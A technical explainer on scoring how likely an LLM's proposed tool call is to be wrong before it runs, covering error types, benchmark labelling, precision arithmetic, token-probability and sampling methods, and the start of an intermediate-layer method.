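# Detecting likely-hallucinated tool calls before they execute

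## What makes a tool call wrong, and how a detector is judged

A tool call is a structured request that a language model writes and ordinary software carries out. It names a function, such as a weather lookup or a bank transfer, and gives values for its arguments. Developers use tool calls, also known as function calls, to connect models to databases, payment systems, calendars and other programs. A model generates a call the same way it generates a sentence, so a call can be correctly formatted but still wrong. It may name a function that doesn't fit the user's request, or contain an account number that appears nowhere in the conversation.

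A hallucinated call is one whose function or arguments have no support in the request, the context or the list of available tools. A detector is any method that scores how likely a proposed call is to be wrong. Scoring the call before it runs matters because some effects are permanent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of transferring money and deleting data.

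### One transfer, from request to execution

Take a bank's chat assistant. A customer asks it to send Anna Keller 250 euros for a deposit. The model's prompt already holds a list of functions, each with a schema, which describes the function's arguments, their types and which of them a call must include. One entry is `transfer_funds`. It requires an account number (text) and an amount (a number), and it has an optional currency that defaults to euros. The model reads the list and the request and writes:

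```json
{"name": "transfer_funds",
 "arguments": {"to_account": "DE-4471", "amount": 250}}
```

No money has moved yet, since the model has only written text. A separate program parses the text, finds the function and runs it with those values. The result goes back to the model, which then writes a reply to the customer. A detector can act after the parsing, when the call is complete and every argument can be examined, but before the function runs and can do any harm.

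Whether this call is right depends on where "DE-4471" came from. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a correct value can reach a call: the model may copy it from the conversation, take it from the result of an earlier call, reformat it, fill in a default from the schema, or infer it. If an earlier lookup returned DE-4471 for Anna Keller, the transfer is fine. If the model made the number up or picked the neighbouring entry in the list of payees, the transfer is wrong, but the call looks the same.

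### What a fixed rule catches and what it lets through

The simplest test is a schema check, which applies fixed rules to confirm that the function exists and that its arguments have the required names and types. A call to `send_money` fails if the tool list contains only `transfer_funds`. A call also fails if it omits the amount or gives it as "two hundred and fifty" where the schema requires a number. These verdicts are certain, take almost no compute, and don't require a statistical detector. But a call with an invented account number in the right format still passes, as does a transfer the customer never ordered.

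Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, an Amazon study that trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations, distinguish five types of error. They line up with the schema check like this:

| Error type in Healy and colleagues | In the bank example | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Function selection | The model calls `send_money`, which does not exist | Yes |
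| Completeness | The call has no amount | Yes |
| Parameter | The account number is malformed, or belongs to someone else | Only if the type is wrong |
| Function appropriateness | The customer asked for a balance and the model calls `transfer_funds` | No |
| Tool bypass | The model reports a finished transfer and never calls anything | No, there is no call to check |

Healy and colleagues formally define a parameter error as a value outside the function's valid domain, but when labelling calls they count any argument that differs from the reference call. Read strictly, the formal definition would not count a stranger's real account number as an error, because the number is inside the valid domain. The broader definition is more useful because a bank would worry about paying the wrong person.

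Tool bypass, where a model skips a tool it should have used, leaves a detector no call to score. A detector also has nothing to score when the model is right to skip the tool. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) released a public set of requests with reference calls that many later experiments reuse, and 240 of these requests come with a function that cannot solve them. Correct refusals on these requests can't be scored, so Ye and colleagues kept only the requests on which a model made a call anyway, which left between 37 and 215 depending on the model.

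*RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal et al., 2026) used fixed rules to check tool calls from six small open models in three stages: whether the function is on the list, whether the arguments fit the schema, and whether the user's request supports the values. On requests from BFCL, with lists of 5 to 500 functions, the average pass rates at the three stages were 66%, 56% and 50%. When the models were allowed up to 15 attempts, and told only that each failed call had been rejected, the rates rose to 99%, 86% and 66%. Retrying removed nearly all invented function names but left many unsupported values.

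Those figures should be read with caution because the third stage can reject a value that the model reasonably inferred. It requires a string to appear in the request and a number to match a number there. The models were also tiny by current standards, with up to about four billion parameters. Their share of BFCL calls passing all three stages fell from 63% with short lists to 9% with long ones.

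Larger models make well-formed mistakes too. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 3,000 requests in Chinese, including 500 traps where the model should not have called the tool. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to make a call on 14% of the requests that needed one, got the arguments wrong on 18%, and made an unneeded call on 29% of the traps. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 34%, 17% and 33%. Wrong dates and time ranges were the largest group of argument errors for every model, ahead of missing arguments and other wrong values.

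Newer models have since replaced both of those, and the benchmark is deliberately hard. With an easier mix of requests, GPT-5.4's rate of unneeded calls dropped from 33% to 4%. So the benchmark's error rates are poor estimates of those in ordinary use. The split between error types is still informative, because GPT-5.4 left out required calls about twice as often as it got arguments wrong, and a detector has nothing to flag when a model makes no call.

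Unneeded calls often look sensible. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model given the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" called a function named `lawsuit_search`. The function exists, and its name and the request both relate to law, but it doesn't answer the question.

### How experiments decide that a call was wrong

Measuring a detector requires a set of calls already labeled right or wrong. The labels almost always come from comparing each call with a reference call. In one BFCL item, reproduced in full on Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page, a player says that a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

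Experimenters normalise the model's call and the reference call before comparing them, because some differences in the text, such as writing `k=5` before `n=20`, don't change what a call does. BFCL parses both calls into abstract syntax trees, which keep the function name and arguments but drop spacing and punctuation. The checker in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) sorts argument names, puts numbers into a standard form, and ignores the order of calls where it doesn't matter. Other rules are strict. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), the function name must match, list items must be in the reference order, and if a request needs several calls, one bad call fails the whole answer.

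Healy and colleagues used the same method to produce training data for their classifier. They took conversations from a public dataset, removed the reference call, had a model write its own, and labelled the model's call a hallucination if the function or any normalised argument differed from the reference. This gave 587 wrong calls out of 2,411 for GPT-OSS-20B, 1,036 out of 2,411 for Llama-3.1-8B and 333 out of 2,000 for Qwen-7B.

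Strictly, such a label means only that the call differs from the reference, not that it is wrong. Suppose the reference for the transfer specifies euros and the model leaves the currency to the default, which is also euros. The same money goes to the same person, but a comparison that doesn't account for defaults marks the call as wrong. Exact string matching can also reject a correct call when a value can be written in more than one way, so Xu and colleagues had a language model compare arguments by meaning instead. Healy and colleagues concede that their labels inherit the faults of the dataset and the normalising rules.

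Estimates of how often the labels are wrong vary a lot. Ma and colleagues had two annotators check 100 items from each of two datasets, and the annotators could not confirm 3% and 4% of the "wrong" labels. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the complete records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, including 40 of the 200 from BFCL v4. The 20% rate for BFCL is probably too high for single calls. The audit breaks down one batch of 50 BFCL tasks, all multi-turn, in which 20 of the 25 official failures came from comparing the state of a simulated system after a whole conversation, a check that can fail because of a stray punctuation mark.

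In the audit's clearest case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected tool calls and answered $708, the sum of the two remaining bookings. The benchmark recorded a failure because its expected answer was $1,628, which included reservations the customer was cancelling. The benchmark can also wrongly pass an agent. Another customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return function. It passed because the benchmark checked only that the database was unchanged.

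Sometimes the reference call itself is wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) found incorrect functions and values in the reference calls of ConFETTI, a dataset of 506 conversational entries, and corrected them by review.

Labelling errors distort detector scores. If an acceptable call is labelled "wrong", a detector that correctly lets it through is marked as missing an error, and one that flags it gets undeserved credit. A few per cent of bad labels can easily obscure a difference of one or two points between two methods, but they won't overturn a large one.

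An "unsupported" value, one the user never mentioned, is often correct. In one dataset that Ma and colleagues used, 77% of the values that matched a schema default were right, compared with 75% of the values visible in the conversation. A detector that treats every unstated value as invented would flag many correct calls.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector gives each tool call a score, and a call whose score passes a chosen threshold doesn't run automatically. The software might instead block the call, ask the user to confirm it, fall back on another option or have the model try again. The right threshold depends on how much harm it does to stop a correct call and to run a wrong one.

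A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a correct call that it flags, and a miss is a wrong call that it lets through. Recall is the share of wrong calls that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flags that are justified. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct calls that the detector flags. People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are mistaken, which can be very different.

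Suppose a system makes 1,000 calls, of which 80 are wrong. A detector catches 75% of the wrong calls and flags 10% of the correct ones. It therefore catches 60 wrong calls, misses 20, and flags 92 of the 920 correct calls. Of the 152 flagged calls, 60 are wrong, so the detector's precision is 39%. If flagged calls are blocked, 848 calls run and 20 of them are wrong, so the error rate among executed calls falls from 8% to 2.4%.

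On these numbers, the detector removes most of the errors, but most of the calls it flags are correct.

If the model improves until only 1% of its calls are wrong and the detector stays the same, then 100 of every 10,000 calls are wrong and the detector catches 75 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 correct calls, so only 75 of its 1,065 flags, about 7%, are justified. A person reviewing the flagged calls would see about 13 correct calls for every wrong one, and might reasonably stop reading them.

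The general formula, with *w* for the share of calls that are wrong, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is:

precision = *r·w* / (*r·w* + *f·*(1 − *w*))

When *w* is small, the second term makes up most of the denominator. For half its flags to be justified at a 1% error rate, this detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.76% without losing any recall.

The formula also works in the other direction, which can make published results misleading. The models in Healy and colleagues' paper got 17% to 43% of their calls wrong. The table below shows how the same imaginary detector performs at those error rates and at the two from the example.

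| Share of calls that are wrong | Flags per 1,000 calls | Flags that are justified | Wrong share of executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 379 | 85% | 17% |
| 24% (GPT-OSS-20B) | 258 | 71% | 8% |
| 17% (Qwen-7B) | 208 | 60% | 5% |
| 8% | 152 | 39% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 0.3% |

The detector is the same in every row, so a precision of 85% measured with a weak model does not predict its precision in a product with a strong one. Accuracy, the share of all calls that the detector classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. With 8% of calls wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 92% accurate, while the one in the example is 88.8% accurate.

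Researchers often prefer a measure that doesn't depend on the error rate or on any one threshold. The usual choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give correct calls the more suspicious scores. If the detector in the example could only answer "flag" or "don't flag", its AUROC would be 0.825.

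AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all correct calls. It also can't simply be averaged across tasks. Ye and colleagues point out that a detector can rank calls well within each of two kinds of request but worse on the mixture, for instance if one kind generally gets higher scores. Real systems handle mixtures and usually need a single threshold. A more practical measure is the accuracy of the calls that remain after some share of the most suspicious ones is held back. The example detector holds back 15% of calls and raises accuracy from 92% to 97.6%.

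Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector's scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that of the calls scored 80% likely to be correct, about 80% are. The common measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, which is ideally zero. In an extreme case from Ye and colleagues, a model is right half the time and the detector gives every call a 50% chance of being correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for choosing which calls to stop.

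A detector that ranks calls well but states the wrong probabilities is easier to fix than the reverse, because its scores can be rescaled on some labelled calls without changing the ranking. Without rescaling, the raw scores may mean very little. Ma and colleagues looked for the threshold at which each of their checkers (detectors that are themselves models reading the call and its context) accepted 80% of correct arguments on one dataset. The threshold was 0.631 for one checker and 0.002 for another, so setting both to 0.5 would have made them behave very differently.

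### Four places to look for evidence

Detectors differ mainly in what they read, and that decides who can use them.

The first source is token probabilities. A model writes a call in small pieces of text called tokens, each with a probability, and a low probability at the account number may mean the model guessed it. Checking the probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the software serving the model has to expose them, and Ye and colleagues note that they are usually unavailable for the leading closed models.

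Repeated sampling needs less access to the model. The system asks the model for the same call several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. This works with any model that answers requests, but each extra answer costs money.

Internal activations are the vectors a model computes for each token on the way to its output. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to recognise wrong calls from them. This requires labelled calls for training and access to the model's activations, which in practice means running the weights on one's own machines.

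A second model can check the proposed call by reading it as text. This checker needs no access to the first model's workings, but it does need the right context. Ma and colleagues cut off the checker's input and moved the source of a correct value past the cutoff, while leaving a wrong value in view. The AUROC of four checkers fell from 0.92–1.00 to 0.40–0.49, worse than guessing. Three of the four then received the full history and recovered to 0.98 or better. In the bank example, a checker that never sees the lookup of Anna Keller's account has no sound basis for approving the transfer.

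## Token probabilities and repeated sampling: the Oxford and Apple benchmark

Token probabilities and repeated samples both come from the model that wrote the call, and neither requires labelled calls for training, so they are the natural methods to try first. Ye and colleagues, from Oxford and Apple, compared them on tool calls in what they believe was the first benchmark of its kind. Adding up the uncertainty in a single call's token probabilities worked about as well as comparing ten sampled calls, with a fraction of the computation. The best scores had an AUROC of only a little under 0.8, which is enough to stop somewhat more than half of the wrong calls if the system also stops about a quarter of the correct ones.

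An earlier paper, *Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025), estimated how far to trust the final answer of a model that consults a tool, such as a classifier that identifies flowers from their measurements. It added the uncertainty in the model's answer to the uncertainty in the tool's result. Its practical formula leaves out uncertainty about the call itself and needs the tool's output, so it can't stop a bad transfer from executing.

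### Eight models and a thousand requests

The benchmark covers eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters. The main set of requests came from four parts of BFCL. In 400 requests, the model has one function and must call it once, for example to find the area of a triangle. In another 200, it must also pick the right function from several. Another 200 require several calls, for example to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5 on Spotify. The last 200 require both choosing among functions and making several calls. On average, the models got just under 92% of the easiest group right and 79% of the hardest.

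Each model first answered every request by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at each step. A real system would run this call, and Ye and colleagues labelled it by comparing its syntax tree with the reference. Each model then wrote ten more answers at temperature 1, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The single-call scores do not use these extra answers.

The team dropped greedy answers that did not parse, because an invalid call can't move money. This removed 3.4% of answers on average, but 16.8% (168 of 1,000) for one Gemma model. Counting these answers as errors instead barely changed the methods' ranking.

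### Three ways of adding up doubt

A model gives every token it writes a probability *p*. The negative logarithm, −ln *p*, turns this into a measure of doubt. It is 0 for a certain token, 0.11 for a token at 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. A call has many tokens, and there are three simple ways to combine them into one score:

- The largest score is the doubt at the single most doubtful token: max(−ln *pᵢ*).
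- The summed score adds the doubt over all tokens: −Σ ln *pᵢ*.
- The average score divides that sum by the number of tokens.

Suppose the transfer to Anna Keller takes 40 tokens. The model assigns 38 of them a probability close to 1, one a probability of 0.9, and another 0.6. The 0.6 token is perhaps in the account number, where "4471" could have been "4417".

| Score | Calculation | Value | Converted back to a probability |
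|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | −ln 0.6 | 0.51 | 60% |
| Summed | −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 | 0.62 | 54% |
| Average | 0.62 / 40 | 0.015 | 98.5% |

Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the summed score gives the chance that the model would write exactly this call, token for token, if it sampled at temperature 1. Here that chance is 54%. The average obscures this uncertainty because it includes 38 tokens that were never in doubt, many of them brackets, quotation marks and argument names that the format largely determines.

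This matters when the system compares calls of different lengths. A second call with ten tokens, nine certain and one at 0.85, has an average score of 0.016, which makes it look slightly more suspicious than the transfer. But the model would write the short call 85% of the time and the transfer only 54% of the time.

The summed score has the opposite weakness, because small uncertainties add up. Forty tokens at 0.985 each give a sum of 0.60, nearly the same as one very uncertain token in an account number. Long calls therefore tend to look more suspicious, which is sometimes correct because they have more places to go wrong. To see how much of the signal was just length, Ye and colleagues also tested token count alone as a score. It reached an AUROC of 0.61 on the four groups combined, and 0.49 once they added unanswerable requests, so length explains only a small part of the results below.

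The summed score for a greedy answer is called G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for it. If a model's uncertainty is defined as the expected penalty on its own outputs, the choice of penalty determines what has to be computed. A logarithmic penalty leads to entropy, which depends on every possible output and therefore requires sampling. A penalty of 0 for the most likely output and 1 for any other leads to one minus the probability of the most likely output, which requires only that one sequence. Finding that sequence exactly is infeasible, but greedy decoding usually comes close.

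### Semantic entropy, step by step

The main sampling method in the benchmark is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to catch arbitrary wrong answers in ordinary text. The idea is that a model which is making something up will make up something different each time. Since there are many ways to phrase the same answer, the method compares meanings and ignores wording. For tool calls it works like this:

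1. Sample the model's answer to the same request several times, here ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Measure how evenly the samples spread over the groups. If *qₖ* is the share of group *k*, the entropy is −Σ *qₖ* ln *qₖ*.

If all ten samples send the money to DE-4471, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If seven use DE-4471 and three use DE-4417, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is 0.61. With ten different account numbers, it would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. One version of the method uses these counts, and another weights each group by the probabilities of its sequences. The two versions performed almost identically in the benchmark.

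Tool calls differ from prose in the second step. Suppose that four of the seven correct transfers list the account first and three list the amount first. Comparing the exact text splits them into separate groups and raises the entropy from 0.61 to 1.09, although the model's uncertainty about where the money should go has not changed. Grouping by syntax tree avoids this because it puts two samples in the same group if their functions and arguments match, regardless of argument order.

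The usual way to group answers in ordinary text is textual entailment, in which a second model judges whether two answers imply each other. Ye and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and got an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact text matching on the same calls. The pairwise comparisons also added hours of computing. They explain that whether two calls are equivalent depends on their structure, while entailment is a relation between statements. For example, a transfer of 250 euros and one of 2,500 are very different calls, even though their text is very similar. They tested only one model on one set of requests, so the result is a reason for caution about entailment rather than a precise estimate of its performance. Bouchard (2026) reports a similar result for program code in *Functional Entropy*, where grouping sampled programs by behavior consistently predicted errors better than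 grouping them by entailment.

### What the comparison found

The table gives the average AUROC over the eight models. The last two rows add the calls that models made on BFCL's unanswerable requests.

| Requests | Largest | Average | Summed | Semantic entropy, exact text | Semantic entropy, syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Choice of functions | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
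| Several calls | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Choice and several calls | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All four combined | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| One function, plus unanswerable | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| All four, plus unanswerable | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The summed score ranks first in every row but one, but most of the gaps are small. The standard errors are around 0.025 on the combined set and 0.045 or more on the individual groups. Ye and colleagues also compared the summed score with the syntax-tree version of semantic entropy model by model, on ten overlapping sets of requests. The median difference favoured the summed score on all ten, but it was statistically significant only on the two sets with unanswerable requests. With only eight models, such a test can miss a real difference. For answerable requests, the results are best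 read as a near tie, although semantic entropy needs ten extra generations.

When the test set combined requests that had one available function with unanswerable requests, the summed score beat semantic entropy for all eight models. A typical unanswerable request asks for the area of a triangle when the only function computes body mass index. One plausible reason for the lead is that the first token of the answer often determines whether the model calls a function at all, and the summed score directly includes the model's uncertainty at that token.

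The average score does nearly as well as the sum within each group but drops to 0.71 on the mixture, lower than on any single group. The worked example suggests this happens because answers with several calls are longer and more often wrong, and dividing by length discards that information.

The benchmark also included a method that shows the model its own call and the ten samples, asks whether the call is correct, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. This method reached only 0.68 on the combined set, even though it takes more compute than any other method in the table.

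The near tie contrasts less with question answering than Ye and colleagues suggest. Semantic entropy has a strong record there, but Aichberger and colleagues compared the same kinds of score on trivia, arithmetic and search questions, using six models of up to 70 billion parameters, and found a similar result. The summed score from a single greedy answer averaged 0.721, slightly ahead of the best sampling method at 0.707.

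### Why ten samples add so little

Models assign much higher probabilities to their tokens when they write tool calls. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 on the combined tool-call requests and 0.71 on a set of ordinary questions. Tool calls are more predictable because the prompt lists the functions, the format is rigid, and many values only need copying. If a wrong value has a high probability, the samples repeat it.

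Suppose a model gives one wrong token in a call a probability of 0.97 and every other token a probability of 1. The chance that ten samples all repeat the mistake is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, and when they do, semantic entropy is 0, its lowest possible value. The summed score is 0.03, which still ranks the call as riskier than one with no uncertainty. If the wrong token had a probability of 0.6, all ten samples would agree less than 1% of the time. Sampling therefore detects large uncertainties easily but often misses small ones that the token probabilities still show.

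In one benchmark case, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up events in French history and the market value of two sculptures by Rodin. Its only mistake was in the last call, where it added `year=1882` to the lookup of *The Kiss*. The token probabilities showed some uncertainty at the word `year`, but the next most likely token was much less likely. The samples all contained the same mistake and differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks.

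The same case shows that the benchmark includes some errors a deployed system could catch without a statistical detector. The function's schema lists a sculpture and an artist but no year, so a schema check that rejects unknown arguments would catch this call. Ye and colleagues excluded answers that did not parse but kept parseable ones that broke the schema. It is still unknown how well the scores rank the errors that pass a schema check, which is what a bank would want to know.

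The high average probability can also hide uncertainty about a few tokens. In a 40-token call, an average of 0.97 could mean that three tokens have a probability of 0.6 and the other 37 have a probability of 1. Many calls do contain real uncertainty, and ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for ordinary questions. Sampling misses some errors because the model repeats them, but disagreement between samples isn't rare, at least for models of this size.

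Taking more samples or raising the temperature should make a confident mistake easier to detect. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.97, thirty samples will all repeat it only 40% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 has a similar effect because it flattens the probabilities. With a single rival token, the wrong token's probability falls from 0.97 to 0.91, and ten samples all repeat it 39% of the time. Ye and colleagues tested both changes on the syntax-tree version, which had scored 0.74 on the combined set. Thirty samples raised its score to about 0.77 and the higher temperature raised it to about 0.78, which matches or slightly beats the plain summed score. On the sets with unanswerable requests, it still scored below the summed score.

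Sampling can close much of the gap, but the improvement depends on the settings. On the combined set, it disappeared at a temperature of 2, and at 0.5 the score was worse than at the start. Forty samples were no better than thirty. The best settings were also chosen on the same requests used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates it. Sampling is also slow. On four A100 GPUs, the greedy answers from all eight models took about 40 minutes, while the ten samples took three hours. Thirty samples would take even longer and score roughly the same as the greedy answer's own probabilities.

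### Counting only the tokens that matter

The summed score includes uncertainty about tokens that don't affect what the call does. If the token with probability 0.9 in the transfer was a choice between two equivalent ways of opening a quotation, its probability is unrelated to whether the money goes to the right person. Leaving it out reduces the score from 0.62 to 0.51.

Ye and colleagues wrote a rule-based filter that keeps the tokens that determine whether to call anything, which function to call, which arguments to include, what values they take, and whether another argument or call follows. It drops the rest, mainly fixed punctuation and the later parts of names. The rules use only the model's output, not the reference call. For Ministral, the filter kept 54% of the tokens. Each output format needs its own version, but writing one takes little work. GPT-5.2 wrote one from a few examples,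 and the resulting AUROC differed from the hand-written version's by 0.001 on average.

In the Python-style format that seven of the eight models used, the filter keeps only the first token of a function's name. If a bank offers both `transfer_funds` and `transfer_history`, the first token may well be "transfer" in both cases, and the filter would then discard the token that distinguishes moving money from viewing a list.

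Filtering raised the average AUROC of the summed score from 0.76 to 0.78 on the combined set, and by 0.01 or 0.02 on most others, but these gains are not statistically significant. In the model-by-model comparison, the median change was negative on four of the ten sets, positive on four and zero on two. The average rose while the median change showed no consistent direction, which suggests that a few models account for most of the improvement. There is little reason to expect the filter to help any particular model rank its calls.

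The filter does improve calibration. Ye and colleagues converted each score back into a probability and compared it with how often the calls were correct, using a smoothed version of expected calibration error. On the combined set, the filter reduced the error from 0.147 to 0.091 for the summed score and from 0.075 to 0.053 for the largest score. The summed score tends to underestimate the probability that a call is correct, since uncertainty about any token lowers it, even when that uncertainty is harmless. The average score was the worst calibrated. It is close to the average token probability of 0.97, while fewer than 90% of the calls were correct.

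Rescaling can fix most of this, but not the scores from the method that asks the model about its own answer. Calls that the model gave about a 20% chance of being correct were correct 75% of the time, compared with 63% for calls at 50% and about 90% for calls at 80%. Because the calls with middle scores were correct least often, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can fix them.

### What declining the least certain calls gains

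In practice, a developer would use the filtered sums to block the most uncertain calls. Ye and colleagues tested this by holding back the 30% of calls with the highest sums. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The other two are calculated from those figures for 1,000 calls, 300 of them held back, and have some rounding error.

| Requests | Accuracy if every call runs | Accuracy of the 70% that run | Wrong calls held back | Correct calls held back |
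|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | just under 92% | 96% | about 52 of 80 | about 248 |
| Choice of functions | 90% | 95% | about 65 of 100 | about 235 |
| Several calls | 84% | 90% | about 90 of 160 | about 210 |
| Choice and several calls | 79% | 86% | about 112 of 210 | about 188 |

Halving the error rate on simple requests is a real gain, but about five of every six calls held back were correct. In the hardest group, the score caught just over half of the errors, and nearly two of every three flags were false alarms. If each flag means a question to the customer, a bank that used this score on simple transfers would interrupt 30% of them, mostly unnecessarily. The balance between errors caught and false alarms improves when unanswerable requests are included, and accuracy rises by about ten points, from 75% to 85% on one set and from 80% to 90% on the other.

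Even a strict threshold lets some errors through. When the system ran only the 10% of calls with the lowest uncertainty scores, accuracy on the combined set was 97%. Some of the 3% counted as wrong may reflect faults in the reference calls, which audits have often found. The rest are wrong calls with low uncertainty scores, and no threshold on this score will catch them without stopping nearly all calls.

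Sampling does better than its AUROC suggests when a system rejects at most 30% of calls. One measure compares the errors a score removes with those a perfect detector would remove, averaged over every rejection rate up to that limit. On the combined set, the plain summed score achieved 40% of the possible gain, semantic entropy with syntax trees 43%, and the filtered sum 44%. Semantic entropy beat the plain sum on all eight sets of answerable requests. This fits the arithmetic above, since disagreement among samples is a good sign that the model is very uncertain, and those are the calls such a system needs to catch. Semantic entropy does worse at ranking the confident calls, probably because so many of them tie at or near zero.

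### Larger models and longer conversations

All eight models are small because the strongest open ones were too large for Ye and colleagues' hardware. Anyone using a closed model without token probabilities can still draw samples, with little loss of accuracy on the benchmark. Two methods that need only samples, count-based semantic entropy and self-consistency (the share of samples in the largest group), both reached 0.74 on the combined set.

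That result doesn't carry over to the closed models where it is needed. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), an Amazon study, sampled five calls per request from two models in a widely used closed family. Between 94% and 96% of the resampled calls were identical, which left self-consistency with almost no variation to measure. Its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.62 for these models, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for two open models whose answers varied more. Across the study's five models, the method worked worse the more often the samples agreed, with a correlation of −0.96.

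The benchmark's requests are also single questions with every function in the prompt. Oh, Park and colleagues observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research on model uncertainty still uses single questions, although agents now work through long tasks. Ye and colleagues expect their findings to hold in such tasks because the rigid format of calls, which produces the pattern, stays the same. This is plausible for how the methods compare, but less so for how well they perform. In a long conversation, the model may copy an account number from an earlier lookup that returned the wrong Anna Keller. It would copy every digit with a probability near 1, and the call would look safe by every score in the benchmark. A study of seven models also found that signals of this kind performed close to chance.

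### Borrowing probabilities from an open model

If a closed model's token probabilities aren't available, a developer can use another model's. Zhao and colleagues gave the request, the schema and the finished call to an open model, usually Qwen3-32B, and read off the probability it assigned to each token of the argument values. The open model only has to process the text once, which takes much less compute than generating a new call.

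Raw probabilities of this kind favour values that are common anyway. A second version therefore runs the open model again without the user's request and subtracts:

score = ln *p*(value, given the request) − ln *p*(value, without the request)

Suppose the open model gives the amount "250" a probability of 0.8 when it reads the request and 0.001 when it doesn't. The score is 6.7, so the request strongly supports the value. If the model gives the currency "EUR" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93, the score is 0.02, because "EUR" was likely even without the request. A low score means only that the request provides little evidence for a value, and correct defaults will often score low.

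On calls from the two closed models, these borrowed scores had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, well above that of self-consistency. Their AUROC was still 0.72 on requests where all five samples agreed, and where self-consistency therefore could not rank the calls. For the open models whose samples varied more, the borrowed scores had no clear advantage over sampling.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. On one set of BFCL calls, the version with subtraction reached 0.71 and the raw probabilities 0.55. On a dataset of nested calls, subtraction reached 0.55 and the raw probabilities 0.64. In some settings, wrong calls tended to have higher raw probabilities, because the most natural-looking value was the mistake. Zhao and colleagues conclude that before using the score, a developer must check on labelled calls whether a high score indicates a correct or a wrong call. The method therefore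 needs some labelled data from the system it will guard, even though the open model needs no training.

When the team had Qwen3-32B judge whether a tool call was correct, the probability of its "yes" predicted correctness better than a confidence rating from 0 to 100 that it wrote out. AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets.

Scoring a call with a 14-billion-parameter model took about 160 milliseconds on one GPU. Zhao and colleagues propose hiding this delay by running the scorer while the tool runs, and letting the call through if the scorer times out. Both choices are reasonable for a database query. But a bank transfer has to wait for the score, which adds about 160 milliseconds, and it should be held if the scorer times out.

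## Deciding whether to execute from the model's intermediate layers: the MICE experiment

Token probabilities come from a model's last layer. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, also uses earlier layers. Its detector, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), reads a provisional version of the call from each layer and compares these versions with the call the model finally wrote. It uses the comparison to estimate the probability that the call is correct. The team also calculated how high that probability should be before the call runs, based on how serious the possible mistakes are.

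MICE led to better decisions than the model's own probability, even after recalibration. But when the penalty for a wrong call was nine times the reward for a right one, it did only slightly better than a system that never executed a call.

### Reading a provisional call off each layer

A language model processes text in layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the same matrix also works on those from earlier layers. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the token the model would write if it stopped at an earlier layer.

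The logit lens is only an approximation. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

MICE uses the logit lens in five steps:

1. The model writes a call by greedy decoding.
2. For each earlier layer, the logit lens gives the top-ranked token at every position in the call. Together, these tokens form a provisional call of the same length.
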